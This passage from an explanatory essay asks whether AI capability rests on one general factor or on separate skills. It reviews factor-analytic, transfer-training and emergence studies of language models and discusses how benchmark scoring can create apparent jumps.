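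Burnham has good reasons to call the evidence weak. The second component was only slightly larger than random data would produce. Many scores were missing, so Burnham had to estimate them from similar models before running the analysis. Developers could also have some room to specialize in a mostly deep world, just as two equally fit athletes can train for different sports.

Burnham finds it more telling that developers spend heavily on specialized training material for particular industries, which they would hardly need if one ability determined performance on every task. But that spending might also improve models well beyond those industries. Burnham also suggests testing models on unusual tasks that their developers hadn't prepared them for, to see whether the scores still follow general capability. However, outsiders rarely know what a model saw in training.

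Haznitrama and colleagues came close to such a test when they gave ten models three tasks from neuropsychology: finding the missing piece of a visual pattern, searching boxes for hidden tokens, and sorting cards by a rule that changed without warning. The models' overall results on these tasks correlated at 0.86 with their average on standard benchmarks, which fits a deep world. Their scores on the visual patterns correlated with that average at only 0.09, which is hard to square with a deep world, but with so few models the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.7.

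### A general factor without a general ability

In 1916 the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that Spearman's pattern could arise without a general ability. In his sampling model, the pattern can arise simply because the tests draw on overlapping sets of skills.

In a hypothetical case, models have 100 independent skills, so a model's strength in one doesn't help predict its strength in the others. Each test uses 60 of these skills, chosen at random, and a model's score is the sum of its strengths in those 60. A skill used in one test has a 60 percent chance of being used in another, so any two tests share 36 skills on average.

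If every skill varies equally between models, the variation in each score comes from 60 skills and the variation that two scores share comes from 36, so their correlation is 36/60, or 0.6. With five such tests, the formula given earlier shows that the first component captures (1 + 4 × 0.6)/5 = 68 percent of the variation. The other four capture 8 percent each, so a researcher who saw only the scores would report a strong general factor.

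A deep world can produce the same numbers. Suppose that one general ability accounts for 60 percent of the variation in each test and that the rest is specific to that test. Every pair of tests again correlates at 0.6, and the first component of five tests again explains 68 percent of their variation. The two correlation matrices are identical, so no analysis of them can distinguish the two worlds, however many models it includes. Researchers would have to train a model on one task and measure how its performance on the others changes.

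Thomson's model plausibly describes AI benchmarks. Almost all benchmarks require understanding instructions in English and giving the answer in the right form, and many also involve some arithmetic. To match the average correlation of 0.73 that Ilić and Gignac found, each test would have to use about 73 of the 100 skills.

The model also shows how the equivalence claim could seem true even if it were false. A system that had mastered everything one test required would already have 36 of the 60 skills needed for the next, which is a large head start. But it would still lack the other 24, and those might be the harder ones to learn.

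Krakauer distinguishes two senses of g. Psychometric g is a statistical regularity, and nobody seriously doubts that language models have it. Psychological g would be a single capacity that causes this regularity, and only such a capacity would explain why certain tasks should be AGI-complete.

### What the correlations leave out

Factor analysis can detect an ability only if the models differ in it. Every model in these studies can read English, so reading English explains none of the differences between their scores, even though nearly every test depends on it. Factor analysis also can't detect an ability that all the models lack. So if every current model had crossed a threshold into general capability, or if none had, the correlations between scores would not show it.

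The ADeLe Team, whose members have developed a different method of testing models, base their case against factor analysis mainly on this point. They argue that factor analysis works for people because the structure of human abilities is stable and psychologists spent decades assembling a varied set of tests. In their view, AI has neither advantage, because the population of models changes every few months and most benchmarks cover a small part of what models might do. The team thinks this is why one study of language models found three factors and another found one.

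Testing only a few models makes the problem worse. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) explains that the scores of n models can reveal at most n − 1 dimensions of ability, however many exist, so the scores of four models can reveal at most three.

The samples also consist almost entirely of general-purpose language models and don't include narrow systems such as Deep Blue or the image networks of 2015. Epoch AI warns that its index may give a low score to a highly specialized model that is very capable in its own field. High correlations among general-purpose systems can't show that a narrow system would fail at any one of the tasks, so they have very little bearing on the necessity claim.

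ADeLe starts from a list of abilities instead of trying to discover them. The team defined 18, including attention, several kinds of reasoning and knowledge of various sciences, and rated every test question on how much of each it demands. They then plotted each model's success rate against the level of demand to get a profile of its strengths. Using the profiles of 15 models, the team predicted which questions each would answer correctly on kinds of task that had not been used to build the profile. Given one question that a model answered correctly and one that it got wrong, the method identified the correctly answered one 73 to 85 percent of the time, depending on the model. Predicting individual answers is harder than predicting an average score, which can already be predicted well from one or two numbers.

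The team chose the list of 18 abilities and reports that starting with a different list would have mattered little, as long as the predictions were tested against real results. This makes the list a useful tool, but it is not evidence that there are really 18 abilities.

Models can have between one and three underlying abilities and still perform unevenly, although the team also argues that nobody can consistently believe both. For example, all language models might be strong at recalling law and weak at following a ball under three cups, which would seem very uneven to a person. But if they all improved in the same uneven pattern and differed only in how far they had progressed, one factor would fully describe the differences among them.

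The unevenness shows when people take the same tests as models. Haznitrama and colleagues gave models two versions of a pattern puzzle, one in pictures and one in strings of characters, and the models did better with characters. People average 81 percent on the pictures but scored about 44 percent on the characters in a small trial. A single scale of difficulty therefore can't rank the two versions correctly for both groups.

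Statisticians account for such reversals by rating each test-taker on several abilities and letting each test draw on them in different proportions. A 2026 analysis used four abilities and rated humans, from average people to committees of experts, on the same scales as the models. The best models scored above every human group on scientific knowledge but below the experts on abstract puzzles.

The exact positions are uncertain because only about 6 percent of the possible scores existed, so the analysts had to make assumptions. In four of their ten runs, some of the human groups landed in different positions. But the reversal is clear in the raw scores. Whether a given model is more capable than a given person therefore depends on how much weight one chooses to give each axis.

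### A continuum or separate classes

Even in a deep world, there might be no threshold. A strong general factor means that systems differ mainly along one dimension, but they could be spread evenly along it. Height also varies along one dimension, and there is no point at which people become tall. The Epoch Capabilities Index is a scale of this kind. Its fixed points, 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5, were chosen for convenience, and anyone who said that general capability begins at 160 would be choosing an arbitrary cut-off.

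A correlation matrix can't rule out a threshold either. Suppose half of all systems are narrow and half are general, with nothing in between, and the general ones score 40 points higher on average on every test. Within each group, scores on different tests are uncorrelated, and each test has a standard deviation of about 16 points. The gap between the groups then makes any two tests correlate at 0.6, and the first component of five tests accounts for 68 percent of the variance. A single smooth ability and Thomson's hundred skills produced the same numbers.

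Taxometric methods are designed to tell such cases apart. The psychologist Paul Meehl developed them to find out whether some mental disorders are distinct conditions or the far end of ordinary variation. Psychologists using them since then have mostly found continuous variation. One version needs three tests. The researcher sorts everyone by their score on the first test, divides them into thin slices, and measures how strongly scores on the other two vary together (their covariance) within each slice.

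In the example with two classes, almost everyone in the lowest slice is narrow and almost everyone in the highest is general. The other two tests are unrelated within either class, so their covariance is close to 0 in both slices. A slice near the boundary contains an even mixture of the classes, which raises the covariance to about 400. If a single ability follows a bell curve instead, the covariance is about 160 in every slice. A covariance that peaks in the middle slices is therefore evidence of separate classes, while a constant one is evidence of a continuum. Thomson's model would also give a nearly constant covariance, so the method can be used to look for a threshold but not to distinguish a deep world from a contingent one.

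Researchers have used factor analysis to look for dimensions of ability in language models. They could use the same kind of data for a taxometric analysis, which checks whether systems fall into distinct classes. This would require hundreds of systems with different origins, and tests hard enough to separate the best of them. If the analysis found a boundary, researchers could check it by replacing the tests and adding new families of models. A boundary that marks a structural threshold should stay in roughly the same place.

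Researchers looking for distinct classes of models would have to be careful about what those classes represented. The summary statistics that Ilić and Gignac published suggest that the models form two groups on some tests. On US history the average score was 65 percent, but half the models scored above 79. The kurtosis, a measure of a distribution's shape, was −1.64, where an even spread would give −1.2 and two equal spikes −2. The most likely explanation is that one group was mostly guessing among the four possible answers while the other did well. A taxometric test might well find two classes there. But the median model had 7.2 billion parameters, about the size of Mistral 7B, which many developers used as a starting point for their own models. The higher-scoring group could consist largely of models derived from it.

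## Does learning one task make a system better at others?

Scores on two tasks may rise together because the tasks share an ability, or only because developers work on both at once. Training experiments can separate these explanations. A researcher copies a model, trains the copy on a single task, and tests the copy and the original on other tasks. The two models have the same size, release date and developer, so any difference between their scores must come from the extra training or from chance. If the equivalence claim is right, the copy's scores on the other tasks should rise too, or need little further training to do so. If each ability instead needs its own work, those scores should barely change.

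### Reading a transfer matrix

A transfer matrix is a table of such results. Each row is a task used to train a copy of the model, each column is a task used to test that copy, and each cell gives the change in score from the original model. The following table uses invented numbers, including a 20-point gain on whichever task the copy was trained on. It omits the rows for tutoring and programming to save space.

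| Pattern | Trained on | Translation | Tutoring | Programming | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Translation | +20 | +18 | +17 | +18 |
| Equivalence | Mathematics | +17 | +18 | +19 | +20 |
| Clusters | Translation | +20 | +16 | +1 | 0 |
| Clusters | Mathematics | 0 | +1 | +15 | +20 |
| Independence | Translation | +20 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Independence | Mathematics | −1 | 0 | +1 | +20 |

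If the tasks are equivalent, the values in each row are nearly equal. If they form clusters, training on either translation or tutoring improves the other, and the same is true of programming and mathematics, but training on one pair doesn't improve the other pair. If they are independent, only the trained task improves.

Moderate gains on all tasks would be harder to interpret, because Thomson's overlapping skills could also produce them. In the example with 100 skills, training that improved every skill used in one test would raise the score on another test about 60 percent as much, even if there were no general ability.

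Real matrices can also be lopsided. For example, practice at mathematics may help programming more than practice at programming helps mathematics. Some cells may be negative, because training changes the same parameters that hold a model's other skills. Learning one task can therefore make the model worse at another, which researchers call forgetting.

### What measured matrices look like

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, measured a full matrix for AI agents. They trained a version of Llama with 8 billion parameters using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and training makes the choices behind its successful attempts more likely. The agent worked in four text-based environments: ALFWorld (household chores), WebShop (online shopping), SciWorld (laboratory experiments) and Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing a box to a target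 without getting it stuck). Before this training, it completed 21.9 percent of the chores, 38.3 percent of the shopping tasks, 18.0 percent of the experiments and 14.1 percent of the puzzles. The table shows the change in percentage points.

| Trained on | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | +60.6 | −7.8 | −4.3 | −8.0 |
| WebShop | −4.9 | +28.7 | −5.1 | −4.2 |
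| Sokoban | −1.9 | −4.3 | +35.7 | −5.0 |
| SciWorld | −2.1 | −2.5 | −2.1 | +20.2 |

The agent improved a great deal at whatever it practiced and got worse at everything else. It completed 18.0 percent of SciWorld's laboratory experiments before practicing other tasks, 13.0 percent after practicing Sokoban, an abstract grid puzzle, and 10.0 percent after practicing chores in ALFWorld. Liu and colleagues stress that Sokoban generalized better to SciWorld than ALFWorld did, but it only lowered the score less. Because chores look much more like laboratory work than Sokoban does, the comparison still shows that surface resemblance is a poor guide to transfer.

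The researchers suspected that training does less harm when an environment gives the agent more text to read and requires longer plans. Four environments that differ in many other ways are too few to establish this, so the team tested the first idea directly by adding irrelevant details, such as the color of a wall, to the training tasks. This raised the average score in the other environments in all six comparisons. One agent trained on WebShop with these added details completed 25.8 percent of the chores, more than before its training.

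Other experiments have found gains. In *Transferability for General Reasoning*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train small language models on one of six kinds of problem at a time, with 1,000 problems of each kind. Training on questions about tables raised scores by 14.6 points on problems that involve working out what a program does, while training on mathematics raised them by only 5.0. Training on a mixture of all six kinds led to higher scores on every kind than training on any single kind, even the one being tested.

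They also looked for the reason in the training itself. A training step on one task moves the model's parameters against that task's gradient, which is the direction in which its error grows fastest. If g₁ and g₂ are the gradients for two tasks and η is the step size, a step on the first task changes the error on the second by about −η⟨g₁, g₂⟩. The second task's error falls if the gradients point in similar directions and rises if they point in opposite ones. The gradients for tables aligned with those for science, logic and working out what programs do. Those for mathematics and programming had little in common with any of the others, and least with each other.

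That looks like one cluster and two isolated tasks, but Yang and colleagues suggest the pattern may arise because developers had already trained these models on so much mathematics and code that further practice only refined two strong skills. Mathematics had the opposite role in a different experiment. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calculates a guaranteed accuracy for models trained in one of four domains and tested in another. Nine of the twelve pairs showed an improvement over the original model. Training on mathematics helped in all three of the other domains and produced the largest gain, 25.9 points on general reasoning. Mathematics was also the hardest domain to improve by training on another, and practice at writing database queries lowered the mathematics result by 4.0 points.

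The two experiments used different models, tasks and measures, so their results don't contradict each other. Together they show that a task's place in a transfer matrix depends on what the model has already learned, so a cluster that appears in one model but not in another is not a structural feature of the tasks.

Robotics tasks seem to form a cleaner cluster. *One for All* (2026) trained each model on one of five robot-arm jobs and tested it on all five. Four of the jobs involved placing or sliding objects, and a model trained on any of these also got better at predicting future rewards in the other three. A model trained to press a button got much worse at predicting rewards in the other jobs. However, its training rewards were on a very different numerical scale, which may explain the split more than any difference in skills.

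These experiments count against a strong version of equivalence, in which practice at any demanding task improves performance on all the others. They are weaker evidence against the claim about AGI-complete tasks. That claim is about systems that can already do something very hard, which doesn't include an agent that completes a third of its shopping tasks.

### Training on mathematics alone

Developers train models heavily on mathematics, and many researchers treat it as a stand-in for general reasoning. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 openly available models tuned for reasoning. Most of the models that had become good at mathematics had not become correspondingly better at other tasks.

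Those models differed in many ways, so the researchers also ran a controlled experiment. They trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics questions. One copy learned by imitating a larger model's worked solutions, and another learned by reinforcement, with a reward for each correct final answer. The scores are percentages.

| Test | Original | Imitation | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
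| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Questions in a conversation (CoQA) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |

Training on the same mathematics questions raised the programming score by 11 points under one method and lowered it by 8 under the other. Transfer from mathematics to programming therefore depends on how the system learned the mathematics as well as on the two subjects.

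The planning result probably isn't the most impressive transfer in the table, although it looks that way. A third copy, which imitated shorter solutions, also rose from 10.7 to 69.3, so three different kinds of training produced nearly the same gain in a subject that none of them covered. The most likely explanation is that the original model often knew the answer but didn't give it in the form the test expected.

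This single test strongly affects Huan and colleagues' summary figure, the Transferability Index, which divides the average relative gain on other tests by the average relative gain on mathematics. The planning test's rise from 10.7 to 65.4 counts as a gain of 511 percent, while the 15-point rise in science counts as 35 percent. For the copy trained by reinforcement, the index on other reasoning tests is about 80 percent, but the published scores give about 15 percent without the planning test. On tests that need little reasoning, the index is 29 percent, and it drops to about 5 percent without the conversation test, on which the original model scored only 10. The gains in science and programming are still substantial, but training on mathematics did not improve everything.

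Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, studied the same kind of training in more detail. They wrote or collected questions that each test mainly one skill: calculating, listing every case, simulating a process, recalling a fact, or spotting an error. A physics problem about a block on a spring normally needs several of these skills, so a wrong answer doesn't show which one failed. Reinforcement on mathematics left models with a fairly even profile across the five skills. Imitation made the profile very uneven, and in one smaller model it tripled the score for spotting errors while simulation and listing fell below their starting levels. Neither method helped much on everyday tasks outside mathematics and science. The largest models in this analysis were the same copies that Huan's team had trained, so the analysis is more useful for explaining the earlier result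 than for confirming it.

### New ability or better use of an old one

A model can score higher without being able to do anything new. *ROSS* (2026) examined 98 hard mathematics problems that earlier versions of a model had solved at least once. A later version got the right answer on 37.7 percent of single attempts. When allowed 32 attempts at each problem, it solved 97 of the 98. Training could therefore more than double this model's single-attempt score just by making it solve reliably the problems it could already solve sometimes.

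The same may be true of gains that appear to transfer. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found that practice on ordinary chat requests, with a second network grading the answers, improved mathematics and programming almost as much as practice on mathematics did. Chat is unlikely to have taught the models much mathematics, so the training probably drew out an ability they already had. In a transfer matrix, this would produce a column of high numbers that readers could easily mistake for equivalence. The transfer didn't work in the other direction, since answers to open-ended requests improved only with a grading network, and more so when the practice requests were more open-ended.

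Counting successes over many attempts, before and after training, is a simple way to tell new ability from greater reliability. If the original model solves a problem once in 32 attempts, and the answer is too hard to guess, the model already had the ability. The accuracy figures from the experiments on mathematics and on agents don't include this comparison for subjects outside the training, so they can't show which kind of gain occurred.

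A shared answer format is another possible explanation for transfer. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a report by the team behind the Qwen models, describes training a model to predict what a computer terminal will print after a given command. The model's score for terminals rose from 32.8 to 47.0. Its scores also rose in three areas left out of this stage of training, from 52.0 to 63.5 for software engineering, from 20.2 to 32.0 for web search, and from 53.5 to 58.5 for calls to outside tools. This is close to the similar gains across tasks that would be expected if the tasks were equivalent.

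However, the scores in every area measure how well the model predicted a computer system's responses, not how well it could program or search. Another AI model graded the predictions for format, accuracy, consistency, realism and quality. Gains appeared in all four areas within the first ten training steps. The Qwen team infers that the model had learned general facts about how environments respond to actions. But the model had no earlier training in this task, so it may have quickly learned what a good prediction looks like, which would explain such rapid gains at least as well.

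A second experiment in *Qwen-AgentWorld* deals better with this objection. The model practiced predicting responses in single exchanges, then had to carry out long tasks using tools, which requires a quite different form of output. It completed 39.6 percent of a set of terminal tasks, up from 33.3, and its score on a test of calling software functions rose from 62.3 to 71.3, even though the prediction training had included no function calls. The share of correct predictions it made while working also rose, from 69.9 to 78.3 percent. This is good evidence that a skill transferred from one task to another. It would be stronger if a second copy had been trained for the same amount of time on something other than prediction, because any extra reinforcement might have made the model more reliable.

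Leaked test questions are harder to rule out. If a test's answers were in a model's original training data, practice in mathematics might simply make the model better at retrieving them. Comparing the copy with the original doesn't rule this out, because both were trained on that data. Qwen's team kept the test tasks out of its own prediction training, but they could still have been in the model's earlier training data. Games whose hidden facts change each time are a safer test.

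### Learning an unfamiliar game

A system might transfer little from translation to therapy and still be good at learning new tasks. That would fit a threshold based on the ability to learn any task from a description. *LatentGym* (Mittal, Castellani and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of games to measure how well models learn new tasks. In one, a model has to find a whole number between 1 and 1,000 and is told after each guess whether the target is higher or lower. It plays ten rounds without being told that the target always comes from the same short list, such as 592, 781 and 926. A person who noticed the repetition would start guessing those numbers.

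Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are not among the latest models, kept starting from the middle of the range. In a version with a wider range, Gemini wrote that every earlier target had fallen between 1,461 and 2,278, but it didn't use this pattern and started the next round with 5,365.

Training can improve a model's ability to learn during a task. Mittal and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on separate rounds and another on whole sequences, which rewarded the second copy for using early rounds to do better in later ones. On number guessing, the original model scored 2.23 points over ten rounds, the first copy 3.36 and the second 5.78. The comparison separates skill at a game from the ability to learn during it, because the first copy had become a better player but did slightly worse in the last round than in the first, while the second copy improved by 75 percent.

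To find out whether that ability transfers, the researchers trained a model on three games and tested it on a fourth.

| Game left out | Original | Trained on the other three | Trained on all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number guessing | 2.97 | 3.57 | 7.92 |
| Hangman | 4.68 | 5.65 | 8.55 |
| Word ladder | 4.58 | 5.15 | 8.89 |
| Choosing when to accept a candidate | 4.76 | 4.84 | 9.54 |

Models improved by an average of 14 percent on the game left out of training. These gains were 2 to 25 percent as large as the gains from training that included the game. Even these gains may not come from learning from experience. In number guessing, the model did worse in the last round than in the first, so its higher total came from playing better throughout rather than from improving as it played.

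Longer games gave a similar result at first. Epoch AI tested leading models on *Earthborne Rangers*, a fairly obscure card-based board game in which a player explores a wilderness and completes up to 21 objectives. Its *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported that the models' scores stayed about the same over 10 or 30 games, even though they could take notes. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored higher than models from a year earlier, but did so from their first games. They stuck to a few types of deck instead of using the practice games to explore. An experienced player's guide added only two to three and a half objectives, so poor note-taking was not the whole problem.

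That finding is already out of date. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* now measures learning by giving a model eight practice games followed by two final games, then comparing its better final score with its better score when it plays only two games in total. In July, the difference was negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from practice in one setting, and other leading models had gained two or three. After an outside audit, Epoch AI accepted that its handling of notes and memory may still understate what models can learn.

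GPT-6 Astra now scores above the median for people who tried the game under similar conditions. Its first results relied on one card that let it skip much of the strategy. The best human player had also found this trick, and Epoch has since banned the card.

Progress was even faster on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out both the rules and the goal. According to Research & Development World, every leading model scored below 1 percent when the test came out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7 percent with the standard set-up and 99.9 percent with one that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves. With the second set-up and the most reasoning effort, Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96 percent of levels. Because the model was the same in both set-ups, the difference in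 scores is another sign that a system can have an ability without being able to use it fully.

These strong results on games that a model has to learn as it plays suggest that leading models have a broad ability to learn, at least in small worlds with fixed rules. ARC Prize, which runs the test, doesn't call Astra an AGI, and points out that the games lack the open-endedness of the real world. The scores also don't show where the ability came from. The test has public games as well as unpublished ones, and OpenAI could have trained Astra on many games of the same kind. The type of puzzle would then be familiar to the model even though the individual puzzles were new.

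### Withholding a whole domain

A decisive experiment would keep an entire field, such as contract law, out of a model's training from the beginning. Researchers would train a series of models of increasing size on everything they can find, and a matching series on the same material with all the law removed. They would then measure each model's general capability with tests unrelated to law. The ordinary models would show how legal scores normally rise with general capability, which would give a predicted legal score for each model trained without law.

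Suppose, with invented numbers, that ordinary models at a certain level of general capability score 70 on contract law, and that a model with neither legal training nor much general capability scores 10. If a third model has the same general capability as the ordinary ones but no legal training, and it scores 64, then its other abilities account for 54 points of the 60-point gap, or 90 percent. That would be strong evidence for a general ability that covers law. If it scores 16, its other abilities account for only 10 percent of the gap, and a developer who wants a model that is good at contract law has to train it on law.

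General capability doesn't include knowledge of what a particular statute says, so the test should supply the relevant texts. Researchers should also give the models a few worked cases and count how many they need to reach the predicted score, since the equivalence claim allows a little extra work. Comparing models across the series of sizes would also test the threshold claim. If general capability appears at a definite point, models should need extensive legal training below that point and hardly any above it.

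LatentGym's test with one game left out has a similar design. But the game was missing only from the last stage of training, and Qwen3-8B's earlier training data almost certainly included text about hangman.

Epoch AI plots each model's score on a board game against the score predicted by Epoch's general capability index. A model above the line plays better than its other results suggest. How to interpret this depends on what the developer trained the model on, which outsiders rarely know. In July, Epoch noted that it had become harder to tell what training data covers as companies spent billions of dollars on it. Epoch thought that focused training could probably raise scores on the game, and that companies hadn't made this a priority. Scores have improved since then, which could come from better general learning or from practice on similar games.

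Researchers outside the large companies could run the full experiment on small models. They would have to remove legal content from news reports, novels and online arguments as well as textbooks, and pay for two complete series of training runs. If the small models failed at law, defenders of a threshold could reply that none of the models had reached the threshold. The leading developers could run the experiment on larger models, but they would have to pay to train one without legal knowledge, which their customers want.

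## Do capabilities appear suddenly or gradually?

If general capability begins at a definite point, a growing system should change abruptly when it reaches that point. Researchers have reported many abrupt gains in language models, but a gain can be abrupt in different ways. A score can jump because of how a test counts answers, as when one more mark turns a fail into a pass. An ability can jump, as when a child who has been guessing at subtraction suddenly grasps how to borrow. A system's usefulness can jump after a tiny improvement, as when a boat's range grows from 99 kilometers to 101 and it can now reach the nearest island, 100 kilometers away. The threshold claim is about what systems can do, so only a jump in ability directly supports it.

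### How scoring can create a jump

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. Nobody could predict such an ability from the trend in smaller models, because their scores stay at the level of guessing. On a test of arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, GPT-3 models with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero, and the score rose sharply at 13 billion. On Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance. Its developers suggested that the architecture might be the cause, but Google's PaLM, which has the same basic design and 540 billion parameters, later beat chance.

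These thresholds differed between model families. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, scores rose well above chance at 70 billion parameters in the Chinchilla family and at 280 billion in the Gopher family. Wei and colleagues accepted that better training data could lower the threshold. They also suspected that scoring could make gradual improvement look sudden, since exact-match scoring gives no credit for a nearly correct answer. On six tasks, they found that the probability models gave to the right answer rose with size even while their scores were still near chance.

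The following year Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that scoring could explain most of the reported cases. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules. One gives credit only if the whole answer matches exactly, and the other only if the model ranks the correct option highest. When the researchers rescored the GPT-3 family's answers to arithmetic problems by counting the wrong symbols, the same answers showed a steady climb instead of a jump. When they set many more problems, even the small models were right more often than chance. They also created a jump on purpose, using a family of image networks that got steadily better at reconstructing pictures as the networks grew. The ability seemed to appear suddenly when the researchers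 counted only the pictures reconstructed with less than a chosen level of error.

Suppose a system must get all 20 parts of a task right, and success on one part doesn't affect success on another. If the system gets each part right with probability p, it completes the task with probability p^20.

| Success on each part | Average number of parts right | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 14 | 0.08% |
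| 80% | 16 | 1.2% |
| 90% | 18 | 12% |
| 95% | 19 | 36% |
| 99% | 19.8 | 82% |
| 99.9% | 19.98 | 98% |

The number of correct parts rises steadily, while success on the whole task stays near zero for a long time and then climbs fast. On a test of 100 such tasks, a system that gets 70 percent of the parts right would probably score zero, and an observer might conclude that it lacked the ability altogether.

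Even when a system must get every part of a task right, its success rate on the whole task can still rise fairly gradually as models grow. To raise that rate from 10 to 90 percent, a system has to cut its failure rate on each part about twentyfold, from 11 percent to half a percent. If the failure rate on each part halves whenever a model grows tenfold, this improvement takes more than four tenfold increases in size. Schaeffer and colleagues could test no GPT-3 models between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, and gaps like this make improvement look more sudden than it is.

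Multiple-choice scores can also jump, even though each answer has only one part, because credit depends on a cut-off. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case, where a hidden score rises smoothly with model size but is measured only as above or below a fixed level. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 24 percent and the most likely wrong option 26 percent. It gets no credit until the right option overtakes the others, say at 27 percent, and then it gets full credit. The score on a whole test jumps in this way only if the model crosses the cut-off on many questions at about the same size. Schaeffer and colleagues found that sudden gains by Google's LaMDA models on multiple-choice tests disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the correct answer.

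Whether a threshold comes from the task or from the scoring depends on whether a partly correct answer is useful. A safe with a 20-digit code stays shut if one digit is wrong, and a proof with one false step doesn't prove its theorem, so the all-or-nothing rule is part of these tasks. If an examiner gives no marks for a 20-digit answer with 19 correct digits, the threshold comes from the scoring. A partly successful translation of a 20-chapter novel is useful for some purposes but not others, because a reader can enjoy 18 good chapters, but a publisher may reject the book because of the other two.

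Even when a task itself requires every part to be correct, the resulting threshold doesn't mark general capability. A narrow system faces the same threshold as a general one, and the threshold depends on the number of parts. For a system to have the same chance of success, its failure rate per digit must be about half as high for a 40-digit code as for a 20-digit code. This calculation assumes that the system can't find and repair its own mistakes.

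### Jumps that remain

Schaeffer and colleagues said that some emergent abilities could be real, and later experiments have found abrupt changes that better scoring doesn't remove. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) observed that size is a poor guide to how much a model has learned. LLaMA, with 13 billion parameters, had beaten the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU after training on more and better text. They therefore compared models by their training loss, which measures how badly they predict the next token.

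"Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective" reports tests of models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 12 tasks over the course of training. All the models were trained on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. Models with the same loss, a measure of their error in predicting text, got about the same scores regardless of size. Scores improved smoothly from the start on eight tasks, but on the other four, models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. Two of those four tasks were also scored with continuous measures, and the turning point remained. One of these measures, the Brier score, did improve earlier, but only to the level a model gets by giving every option the same probability.

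A general threshold would produce a turning point shared by several tasks, but this one is modest. Scores climbed gradually after it, so only the slope changed abruptly. The four tasks were also fairly similar. Two were sets of exam questions, one in English and one in Chinese, and the other two were the same math word problems in each language. The figure of 2.2 applies only to models trained on this text, divided into tokens in this way. Other skills have their own thresholds. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) tested models on recalling sequences from earlier in their input. Models of every size learned to continue a sequence they had begun recalling at a loss of just over 0.1, but they learned to begin recalling it only at about 0.065.

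Chance also affects when an ability appears. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small transformers that differed only in their size and random starting point. The models were trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the results fell into two clusters, with some models mostly succeeding and others mostly failing. The clusters remained when the researchers used a continuous measure of error.

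The share of successful runs rose smoothly as the models grew. A developer who trains only one model of each size sees a failure at one size and a success at the next, and may conclude that the larger size was necessary. Zhao and colleagues did find a real minimum, since no run succeeded until the networks reached three layers in one series and a certain width in another. But most runs failed until the networks were considerably larger.

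Some of the jumps on exam questions may come from models learning the answer format. Zhao and colleagues partly reset a small Qwen model 80 times and retrained it on news mixed with exam questions. When exam questions made up 10 percent of the mixture, one cluster of models scored near zero because they didn't answer in the required form, and the other scored at least 25 percent, the score expected from guessing among four options. Much of the gap between the clusters therefore came from learning how to answer a multiple-choice question. Learning the format can't fully explain Du and colleagues' result, because their models improved smoothly on a reading test with a similar format.

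Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the cause inside the network. They studied Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs for each size. One task was to continue a repeated list of numbers. In a typical run, the probability of the right number stayed very low, then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next. This jump came at different times in different runs, but earlier on average in larger models.

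A transformer's attention patterns determine which earlier tokens it draws on when it predicts the next one. Baherwani and colleagues inserted up to 16 patterns from just after a jump in performance into the copy of the model saved just before the jump. This recovered most of the performance gained in the jump. The jump therefore had a specific cause inside the model, which is better evidence of a real change in ability than a curve of scores.

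But the jump was in one small skill. When the team trained transformers on an artificial task with 16 separate rules, the networks learned the rules abruptly, in a different order and at different times in each run. If a test depends equally on 1,000 such skills, learning each one adds only a tenth of a percentage point to the score, so many sudden gains at scattered times produce a smooth rise. The reverse can also happen, when steady gains in 20 parts produce a sudden gain overall.

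Researchers have found a jump in a broader skill, in-context learning, which is more relevant to general capability. A model learning in context uses earlier text in its input to improve its predictions, which lets it pick up a task from a few examples. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an analysis of 34 transformers in which every model with more than one layer acquired much of this ability abruptly, after training on roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. This resembles a threshold at which systems become able to learn new tasks. However, a two-layer network can make this jump and still be unable to hold a conversation, so general capability must require much more.

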